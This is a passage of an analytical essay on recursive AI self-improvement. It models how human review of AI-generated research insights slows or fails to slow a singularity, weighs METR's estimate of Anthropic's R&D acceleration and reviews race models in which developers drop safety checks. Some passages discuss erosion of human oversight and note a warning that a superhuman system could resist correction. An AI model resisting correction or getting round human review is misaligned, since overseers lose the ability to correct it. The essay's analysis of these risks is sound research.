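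Tadepalli has tried to estimate whether the human share would shrink fast enough. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, which he sets to METR's time horizon, and that people do the longer tasks. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. The human share never reaches zero in his model, but he finds that a singularity is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough and AI becomes efficient enough for a fixed stock of chips to supply the growing amount of AI labour.

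On Tadepalli's central estimate, doubling cumulative research effort cuts the human share to about 40% of its previous level. This raises the limit on research output elevenfold, though a doubling would be enough. The human share shrinks fast enough in 85% of his simulations, but both conditions hold in only 49%, mainly because AI efficiency often improves too slowly. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion.

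His result is a good reason not to assume that a few remaining human tasks would prevent a singularity. But it depends on 96 test tasks representing all of AI research and on task length determining what AI can do. It also leaves out any checks people might insist on for work that AI can already do.

Checking only a sample of the insights doesn't necessarily bring back the singularity. If people check one insight in ten and spend a month on each check, working speed eventually grows about a thousandfold every month, but it stays finite. Speed also stays finite if they check only the tenth insight, the hundredth, the thousandth and so on, because the checks never stop. The singularity returns if people eventually stop checking. It can also return if they check every insight but read an ever smaller sample of the work behind it, so that the reviews shorten fast enough.

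Approving insights in ever larger batches has a similar effect. Suppose AI working speed has reached 32 times its starting value. In each two-month cycle from then on, the systems work for a month, people spend the next month reviewing everything the systems found, and all of it comes into use at once. Working speed rises to about 200 times its starting value after two months and 25 million times after four. If people had approved the insights one at a time, it would have been 256 times the starting value by then.

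In this example, the human time per insight falls towards zero, but each batch still takes two months, so there is no singularity. One could occur if the batches got shorter fast enough, or if insights sped up research before anyone approved them.

If the systems use each insight as soon as they find it, the person is out of the loop, even if every insight is reviewed later. The singularity still arrives at month 24. A reviewer who needs a month per insight would have approved four by then. A developer could avoid this by never letting the systems get more than, say, three insights ahead of the reviewer. Research would start faster than in the one-month example but would later settle at the same pace of one insight a month.

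### Will people remain necessary?

Cunningham and colleagues list the need for people, computing power and data among the things that could break the feedback loop. How long AI research will need people is disputed. Liang comes closest to seeing that need as a lasting limit. He argues that frontier research is full of decisions an AI system can't predict from what it already knows, and that someone has to make them. He expects this to hold for current AI designs but doesn't claim it is permanent.

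He thinks the most likely exception would be an AI system that learned during a task, as people do. If its need for guidance fell in inverse proportion to the time it had spent on the task, total human effort would grow only logarithmically with the size of the task.

Even if total human effort grew only logarithmically with the amount of research, the singularity wouldn't return. If every insight takes the same amount of work, successive insights need human times of roughly 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which have an infinite sum. If each insight takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the logarithm of the total work rises by about the same amount each time, so every insight again needs a roughly fixed amount of human time. The singularity would return only if total human effort stayed below some fixed amount, no matter how much research the systems did.

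Liang accepts that this can happen when a job has a fully specified goal and a machine can check the result. His examples include searching for the best training settings and optimising chip designs. This exception considerably weakens his argument about AI research because, as Lermen points out, research on making AI more capable often has clear scores to improve, such as results on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, mostly lacks such scores. People might therefore become unnecessary for making AI more capable while still being needed to judge whether it is safe.

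Developing new architectures and training methods may take more than raising a score, as Liang could reply, but that doesn't show that the new ideas have to come from people. He himself says an AI thinking a hundred times as fast as a human researcher could reach a year's worth of successive insights in a few days.

Some senior figures at AI companies expect the need for people to be temporary. Lermen cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who predicted a fully automated research system by 2028. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark's argument that each version of Claude could build the next "without human involvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Axios also quotes, says that the company hasn't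 reached that point and that this outcome isn't inevitable.

Both men work for companies trying to build such systems, so their forecasts aren't independent evidence. Still, the view that the human role is temporary seems more likely to be right about capability research, because machines can check the results of so much of that work, though the dates are much less certain.

A temporary limit could still matter. If people spent a month on each of the first 20 insights and then dropped out, the singularity would arrive at month 44 instead of month 24. All 20 extra months would come before AI working speed had risen more than a millionfold.

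### People who stay by choice

People could also stay in the loop after AI could do their part. A month's delay would have the same effect whatever the reason for it, but this delay would be much easier to remove.

If AI can't do a research step, the developer gains nothing by skipping the person who does it, because the research may fail or the systems may pursue the wrong idea. This limit lasts until AI improves enough to do the step. If AI can already do the step, the person stays only because the developer or a government insists on it, and the developer could speed up research at any time by dropping the requirement. Better AI doesn't end this second kind of limit, but the developer gives up more by keeping it.

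The pauses that Davidson and Houlden leave out of their simulation, for understanding the work, checking its safety and assessing legal risk, are mostly of this kind. Ord lists other restrictions that a company or government might choose, including meaningful human control, limits on monthly increases in capability, and compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI so that society and alignment research can keep up.

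Keeping people involved doesn't have to weaken the feedback loop much. Burtsev notes that people can still get most of the gains if they evaluate the AI systems' contributions efficiently and put them to use. In the one-month example, too, every insight still has its full effect, but later.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a person is still necessary. A reviewer who catches serious mistakes today might be doing the same job two years from now, when an AI reviewer would catch more. Between these two cases, AI can do the reviewing but nobody knows whether to trust it. Lermen points out that automated oversight needs a reliable, aligned AI overseer, which alignment research is still trying to produce. Research could go faster without the human reviewer, but nobody would have good grounds for believing that removing the reviewer was safe.

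Human review can also lose its effect without anyone deciding to end it. Lermen notes that people who watch a reliable automated process tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds. Even with a person still signing off on every insight, the singularity would return around month 38 if each approval took 7% less time than the last because reviewers had got used to finding nothing wrong. The effect would be the same as if AI had taken over part of the reviewing.

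Whether a rule limits growth also depends on its details. A monthly review doesn't limit how much progress can happen in a month, as the batch example shows. If people had to approve every doubling of AI working speed separately and spend at least a month on each, speed could double at most once a month. Ord's limit on monthly capability gains would restrict growth directly, but only if regulators or the developer could measure capability well enough to enforce it.

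## How much does AI research still depend on people?

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the new code at several leading AI companies, while people still chose the research questions. The most detailed outside evidence on how this affected the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and staff surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment for it, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

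METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It also concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in research. But Anthropic told METR that AI mainly helped its researchers and that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though METR saw some signs that they would soon matter more.

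### How sure is the doubling?

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If we count each doubling of effective compute as one insight, research speed has roughly doubled.

METR's estimate relies partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an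 otherwise steady pace.

The figure also depends on the method used to analyse the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had two possible explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

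METR judges overall that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3. Its estimate of the speed-up may be too high, because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

The concern about easily checked tasks has a precedent. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found it in three of its four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't focused their training on that kind of work, though it had only about a year of data from before those models and may have missed an acceleration. A company's models could likewise start improving twice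 as fast on an index's tasks without improving twice as fast at research.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Taken literally, this estimate means that AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and that Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

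Causes other than AI could have made research faster, such as a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a breakthrough by Anthropic's own researchers. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR gives these less weight because they may have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted. METR still thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

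Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%. METR acknowledges that this reliance is greater than ideal, and says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit the evidence together.

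Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because individual productivity isn't the same as company-wide progress. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

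Suppose staff worked 12 times as fast, and AI made the whole research process about 1.7 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, about 55% of the process would still have to run at its old speed, and even infinitely fast staff could make the whole process only 1.8 times as fast as before. The twelvefold figure is probably too high, but some gap between the two speedups is to be expected if much of the time goes into experiments and training runs.

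Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from the growth in code that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He compared several models of how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's job. In one, the two count equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, so eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

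Kwa's conclusion depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the gain in that example falls to twofold. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

Even a reliable estimate of AI's contribution wouldn't settle the argument about *r*, the returns to research. Anthropic added computing power throughout the year, so its results don't show what better AI would achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

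### What people still do

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

Suppose human time were the only limit on research, and people spent none on the 26% of the work that Claude leads and as much as before on the rest. Research would then be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

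The two published figures are a poor basis for predicting when people will no longer be needed. If February's share was 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through them passes 90% around February 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that makes near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. All these dates assume that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads, but the easiest work was probably handed over first.

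In September, OpenAI similarly announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that even in the four-to-eight-hour range, people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

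How much this slows research depends on how long the help takes. If an agent needs ten minutes of a person's time on an eight-hour task, AI could still make the task up to 48 times as fast, as long as someone answers straight away. If the agent asks in the evening and gets no answer until morning, most of that gain disappears. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is making strong progress.

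The tasks in these company figures are usually clearly specified. Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results.

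Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation". It can cover open-ended research, which tests with machine-checkable answers leave out almost by definition. It also avoids relying on anonymous conference reviewers, who are overworked and often disagree. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

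Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own. Stronger models have also come out since July. Still, the result fits what METR found at Anthropic with newer models. In McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The agents in the shadow evaluations also had an advantage because people had already picked questions worth asking. Nobody has shown that AI can take over that step at a leading company. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Companies don't publish everything they do, so undisclosed systems could exist, but the companies'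 own claims are consistent with RAND's finding.

But choosing an agenda may take people very little time. If a research director spends a week deciding what a team will do for the next year, that week is about 2% of the calendar time, so Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up from automating the rest at about fiftyfold. Research could therefore become very fast even if people still had to choose the agenda, as long as they didn't have to choose again after every insight.

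### Reviewing what AI writes

Each code change adds more reviewing. At Anthropic, engineers now direct Claude and review its code instead of writing code themselves. If reviewing took an eighth of an engineer's week in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code in the same way would take the whole week. Unless review used to take very little time, Anthropic's engineers must now be reading faster, reading less of the code or leaving some of the reading to AI.

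*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, is a longitudinal study of a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the effects of such an order at one mid-sized company. The amount of code to review grew in step with developers' output, and AI reviewers largely replaced human ones.

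At this company, doubling output was enough to displace most human reviewers. A model that assumes each insight takes a fixed month of human time can't capture that effect. The example comes from only one company, and AI developers may be more careful, since a mistake in their code can waste an expensive training run. But they also face increases in output much larger than twofold.

*Level Up!* cites research in which AI shifted developers' effort from writing code to reviewing it without making them more productive overall. It also warns that a heavy review load can tire people until they read superficially or skip reviews. By contrast, the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code.

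AI can also make human review quicker without replacing it. Developers interviewed for *Level Up!* said that AI reviews helped with both speed and quality, and that they used AI to understand a change or decide which parts needed their attention. For safety, this is very different from saving time by no longer paying attention, but an outsider who saw only the time spent couldn't tell which had happened.

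None of the figures from Anthropic or OpenAI measures the human time per insight. Estimating it would require data on how long finished AI work waits for a person, how long the person then takes, and whether other research can continue in the meantime. Records of how researchers divide their days between doing the work, directing it and checking it would also help.

Such records should also cover the need for checking, which can rise or fall as research becomes more automated. People have more to check if AI makes more mistakes that matter, and a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to do the checking. So a number of review hours that is ample one year could be far too few the next.

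Sarma and colleagues found that leading companies don't systematically report even the simpler numbers, such as how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas.

### What one doubling can show

Some readers of METR's report thought its figures could point to an intelligence explosion. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

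The halving series gives a similar date. If research speed took a year to double, from October 2025 to October 2026, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, the series would end in October 2027. But that date depends entirely on whether the acceleration compounds, and we can't determine that from METR's estimate of 1.9.

The table shows four ways research speed could have averaged 1.9 times its old value over the year. The numbers are illustrative and are not fitted to Anthropic's data.

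| Research speed after October 2025 | Average, first six months | Average, next six months | Speed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary burst | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One lasting jump | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Exponential rise | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperbolic rise | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

In the top row, Anthropic makes a one-off gain and then goes back to its old pace. In the second row, software efficiency grows exponentially at a faster rate. In the third row, research speed itself grows exponentially, so software efficiency grows as a double exponential. Only the bottom row has a singularity, in early 2027.

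Reliable figures for each half of the year would distinguish the first two rows from the others, but not an exponential rise in research speed from a hyperbolic one, because those rows differ by only about 0.1 in each half. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the current pace is some evidence against the top and bottom rows, but it reflects an uncertain judgement and doesn't rule them out.

The length of each doubling would be more informative. In the third row, research speed doubles every 7.1 months. In the bottom row, the first three doublings take 7.8, 3.9 and 2 months. The first doublings differ by only about three weeks, which is too little for any capability index to detect, but the third doubling takes more than three times as long in the third row as in the bottom row. Even several successively shorter doublings wouldn't prove that a singularity was coming, because that also depends on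 whether the generation time keeps falling.

METR's result also can't show whether people are holding the process back. In the opening example, where the first insight takes 12 months and nobody has to approve it, research speed doubles once that insight is in use. If a person has to spend a month on each insight, the first one raises research speed 1.86-fold, and if the person needs six months, the increase is 1.5-fold. Only the first case leads to a singularity, but all three values lie within METR's confidence interval, with 1.5 barely inside it.

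The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without starting a series of ever-shorter doublings. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The pace then stayed roughly steady, as in the second row of the table. Treating that change and Anthropic's as the first two doublings in a series would be a mistake, because one concerns the whole industry and the other a single company, and they seem to have had different causes.

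AI contributed to the recent acceleration, which is a reason to expect more progress from it than from the one in 2024. A new training method may bring a one-time gain, whereas better AI can also help with the next round of research. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment as it received more detailed information.

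The speed-up surprised people who knew the subject well. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the main author on *Slow corporations*, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of a slow takeoff, but it is much weaker evidence for a hyperbolic one, because a lasting jump to twice the old pace would have surprised them just as much.

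## Why would a developer in a race take humans out of the loop early?

As AI systems get faster, a human step of fixed length takes up a growing share of the time each insight needs. The table shows this for the running example, in which the time for the AI work halves with each insight and a person always needs one month.

| Insight | AI work (months) | With the human month | Human share | Gain in speed from dropping the person |
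|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 8% | 1.08-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 14% | 1.17-fold |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 25% | 1.33-fold |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 40% | 1.67-fold |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 57% | 2.3-fold |
| 6 | 0.375 | 1.375 | 73% | 3.7-fold |

By the tenth insight, dropping human review would make the step 44 times as fast. By this measure, a developer's incentive to drop it would be weak at first and become strong as its AI systems got faster.

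### Every review costs the same month

A developer in a race cares mainly about when it finishes, and these percentages are a poor guide to that. Each review adds one month. If people check the first six insights and then drop out, the modelled singularity arrives at month 30. Skipping any one of the six reviews, whether the first or the last, brings it forward to month 29. Skipping a review also saves one month in a race to a finite goal, such as a thousandfold speed-up.

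Suppose two equally fast developers compete for a prize that goes entirely to whoever finishes first. If both plan to have people check six insights, either could win by checking only five. The other would then do better to check four, and so on, until neither checks any. Both therefore keep people in the loop only until AI can do the review itself.

A developer that doesn't know when the race will end has another reason to start with the first insight, because a month saved there helps however long the race lasts. If the race ends at the fourth insight, saving a month on the sixth doesn't help.

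Removing human review also makes a short lead more valuable, which gives developers more reason to remove it. If both developers spend a month on every review, each insight takes more than a month, so a developer a month behind is never more than one insight behind, and its AI systems work at least half as fast as the leader's. Without reviews, a developer a month behind has only four insights when the leader gets its tenth, and the leader's systems work 64 times as fast. Ord argues more generally that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

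The argument for removing humans early holds only if the winner gets almost the entire prize. If customers would buy from both companies, finishing a month late would cost some revenue, and a useful human check might be worth the loss.

The incentive to take humans out of the loop early also depends on having close rivals, because a developer that is a year behind gains nothing by skipping one review, and one that is a year ahead has time for several. Some models assume this closeness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and lists both assumptions among its limitations.

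Finally, each developer has to expect the other to skip reviews too. If the rival will do every review, skipping just one is enough to win by a month, so the developer could keep the rest. It drops them all only if it expects the rival to do fewer reviews than it does.

Developers may fear, without much evidence, that rivals are cutting back on human review, since outsiders can't easily see how carefully a company reviews its AI systems' work. The same fear could affect governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

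### When a check saves time

So far, human review has been pure delay. But people catch errors, and errors cost time as well. Let *p* be the chance that an insight has a fault that a reviewer would have caught and fixed, and let *R* be the repair time if the fault comes to light later. Skipping the review saves the human time *h* and costs *pR* on average, so it speeds the developer up only if

$$pR < h$$

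Suppose one insight in five has such a fault, and the AI has to redo its work on that insight if the fault gets through. The expected rework is 2.4 months for the first insight, 1.2 for the second and 0.6 for the third. If each review takes a month, only the first two save time.

A developer that skips every review loses about 4.8 months to rework and reaches the singularity around month 29. One that keeps the first two reviews loses about 3.2 months in total and reaches it around month 27. So even in a pure speed race, a developer that removed people at the very start could lose to one that waited.

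Other insights may already depend on the faulty one. Redoing those too would at most double the rework, because in the halving series all the later steps together take only as long as the step being redone. This extra rework could make the third review worth keeping too.

But the case for review weakens quickly. Reviewing the first insight saves time if the error rate is above one in twelve. For the second insight the threshold is one in six, and for the third it is one in three. By the fifth, the AI systems can redo the whole step in less than a month, so review wouldn't save time even if every first attempt failed. With more reliable AI, reviews would stop saving time sooner. If only one insight in fifty had a fault, skipping reviews would save time from the start.

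These figures are based on the assumption that faster AI also makes repairs faster, which may not be true of the most serious faults. Lermen points out that people can detect misaligned behaviour without knowing how to correct it. If people needed six months to trace each fault, an error rate of one in five would add an average of 1.2 months per insight, however fast the AI became. The review would then be worth keeping until the error rate fell below one in six.

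A fault might also be impossible to repair. Lermen warns that a strongly superhuman system could resist correction, and its developer might then be unable to retrain it or return to an earlier model. Any chance of such a fault would justify a month's review, if the reviewer could catch it.

The condition also counts only the developer's own time. Suppose that skipping reviews creates a 20% chance that the winner's system causes a disaster that also destroys the prize. If both developers keep their reviews, each has a 50% chance of the prize. If only one skips them, it wins the race and has an 80% chance of the prize, while the other gets nothing. If both skip them, each has a 40% chance.

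Each developer does better by skipping reviews, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither skipped them than if both did. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so the figures would be the same even if the disaster killed millions of people.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety each team would give up in a race of this kind. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

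A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that winning depends more on skill than on taking risks.

The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

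$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
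| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

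Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its own safety precautions. It can be more dangerous for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own, but it can also be safer when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill.

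*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the outcome as a race to the bottom on safety. That fits the argument for early removal well, but partly because the model assumes that less safety always gives a team a better chance of finishing first. This rules out checks that save time by preventing rework. Teams in the model also choose their level of safety only once, whereas a developer in the running example decides again with every insight.

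In later models, developers choose repeatedly. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose in every round whether to take precautions, which cost money and slow them down. The more often the winner has skipped precautions, the more likely it is to suffer a disaster and lose everything.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which people may discover a team's unsafe work and stop using its products. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed, so an unsafe team that works 1.5 times as fast as its one safe rival gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, a one-in-six chance of discovery would cancel that advantage, but the prize for finishing first would still be a reason to take the risk.

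### When rivals might hold back

Self-interest doesn't always favour racing, since a disaster would hurt the racer too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In the paper's model, a country receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, and racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85.

Suppose the two countries are equal and either would be sure to win if it raced alone. Racing alone would then be worth 0.85 to a country, while mutual restraint would be worth 1 − *W*/2. Restraint is better if *W* is below 0.3, which means the loser gets more than 70% of what the winner gets.

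But if only the winner's safety matters, a country that expects the other to race would give up its chance of winning by holding back, without reducing the danger. So mutual restraint and mutual racing can both be stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same thing in a race where two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than a racing firm. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

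- If the risk is low, the firms race, and they can't sustain a permanent agreement to stay within what is safe.
- If it is moderate, they may either race or keep to the pace of safety knowledge.
- If it is high, racing whatever happens is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety is.

Fudenberg and Koh measure risk as a rate of disaster and put the boundaries between these cases at (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. *g* is the speed of safety progress relative to a racing firm, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When β is almost as large as α, the lower boundary is close to zero. If both firms race, each gains little because its rival's progress nearly cancels the profit from its own, so even a small risk can make a mutual slowdown worthwhile.

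The middle case shows why a single firm may not risk slowing down. In one example, the leader is slightly ahead and could slow down until its rival caught up. This would be the leader's best choice if the rival then slowed down too. If the rival would keep racing, slowing down would cost the leader about 1.5% of its expected profits, so it races instead.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. If firms can hide their latest systems for a while, one that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds, so at moderate risk, firms may be able to sustain a slowdown only if that delay is short enough. The conclusions differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. If teams can keep responding, the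 same knowledge lets them discourage cheating. Repeated choices seem closer to AI development, where companies make such decisions over months or years.

Companies won't necessarily hold back. The model assumes that safety knowledge advances regardless of what the firms do. If it advanced only because people kept examining the AI systems' work, a firm that dropped human review would also slow the progress that makes later systems safe.

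### What is a month worth?

Gan (2026) shows in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that rivals can race hard even when a month matters much less than in the argument for early removal, where it decides everything. In Gan's main scenario, a month's head start improves a lab's odds against each rival by about 8%. Among three equal labs, a month's lead raises one lab's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to 35%. The prize is also only half of what the labs stand to gain, because each keeps some value if it loses.

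Even so, the three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the speed that was best for the three labs together, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Waiting a month reduces a lab's expected value by about 0.25% through the delay itself, and by another 2.5% because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize. The lab will therefore accept the delay only if it lowers the labs' shared *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, by at least 2.75 percentage points.

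Suppose a month of human review at one lab lowers the total by 2 points. No lab would do the review alone. If all three labs did it, the total would fall by 6 points, and each lab would lose only the 0.25% from waiting, because no lab's chance of winning the prize would change.

More rivals raise the chance of catastrophe, as they do in *Racing to the Precipice*. The chance is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. If one of three labs slows to the pace that the common rule would set, the others also slow somewhat, but the chance falls only from 75% to 57%.

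Requiring more safety work doesn't stop the race either. When every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs also put more into capability research, and the risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety spending under a common rule. Requiring human review without limiting speed might have a similar weakness, because developers could make up some of the lost time elsewhere.

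These numbers aren't evidence that labs are racing this hard, because Gan sets the value of a head start so that the model reproduces an assumed 18-month race, and takes the 75% risk from a published scenario. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference. The more useful result is qualitative, that a developer can have a strong reason to skip a month-long check even if saving the month only slightly improves its chance of winning.

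### Spending a lead on oversight

A developer with a lead can use some of it for human review. If it is three months ahead, it can stop for three reviews of a month each and still finish at the same time as its rival, and it can choose which insights to check. Checking the earliest insights saves the most time, because rework takes longest there, but later reviews might do more to prevent a disaster, because the systems will be much more powerful by then.

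Armstrong and colleagues give a precise version of this argument. When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. A lead of 0.25 allows a safety level of 25% if enmity is 1, and 50% if enmity is 0.5. The second team could overtake the leader only by taking risks too large for winning to be worth it. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution.

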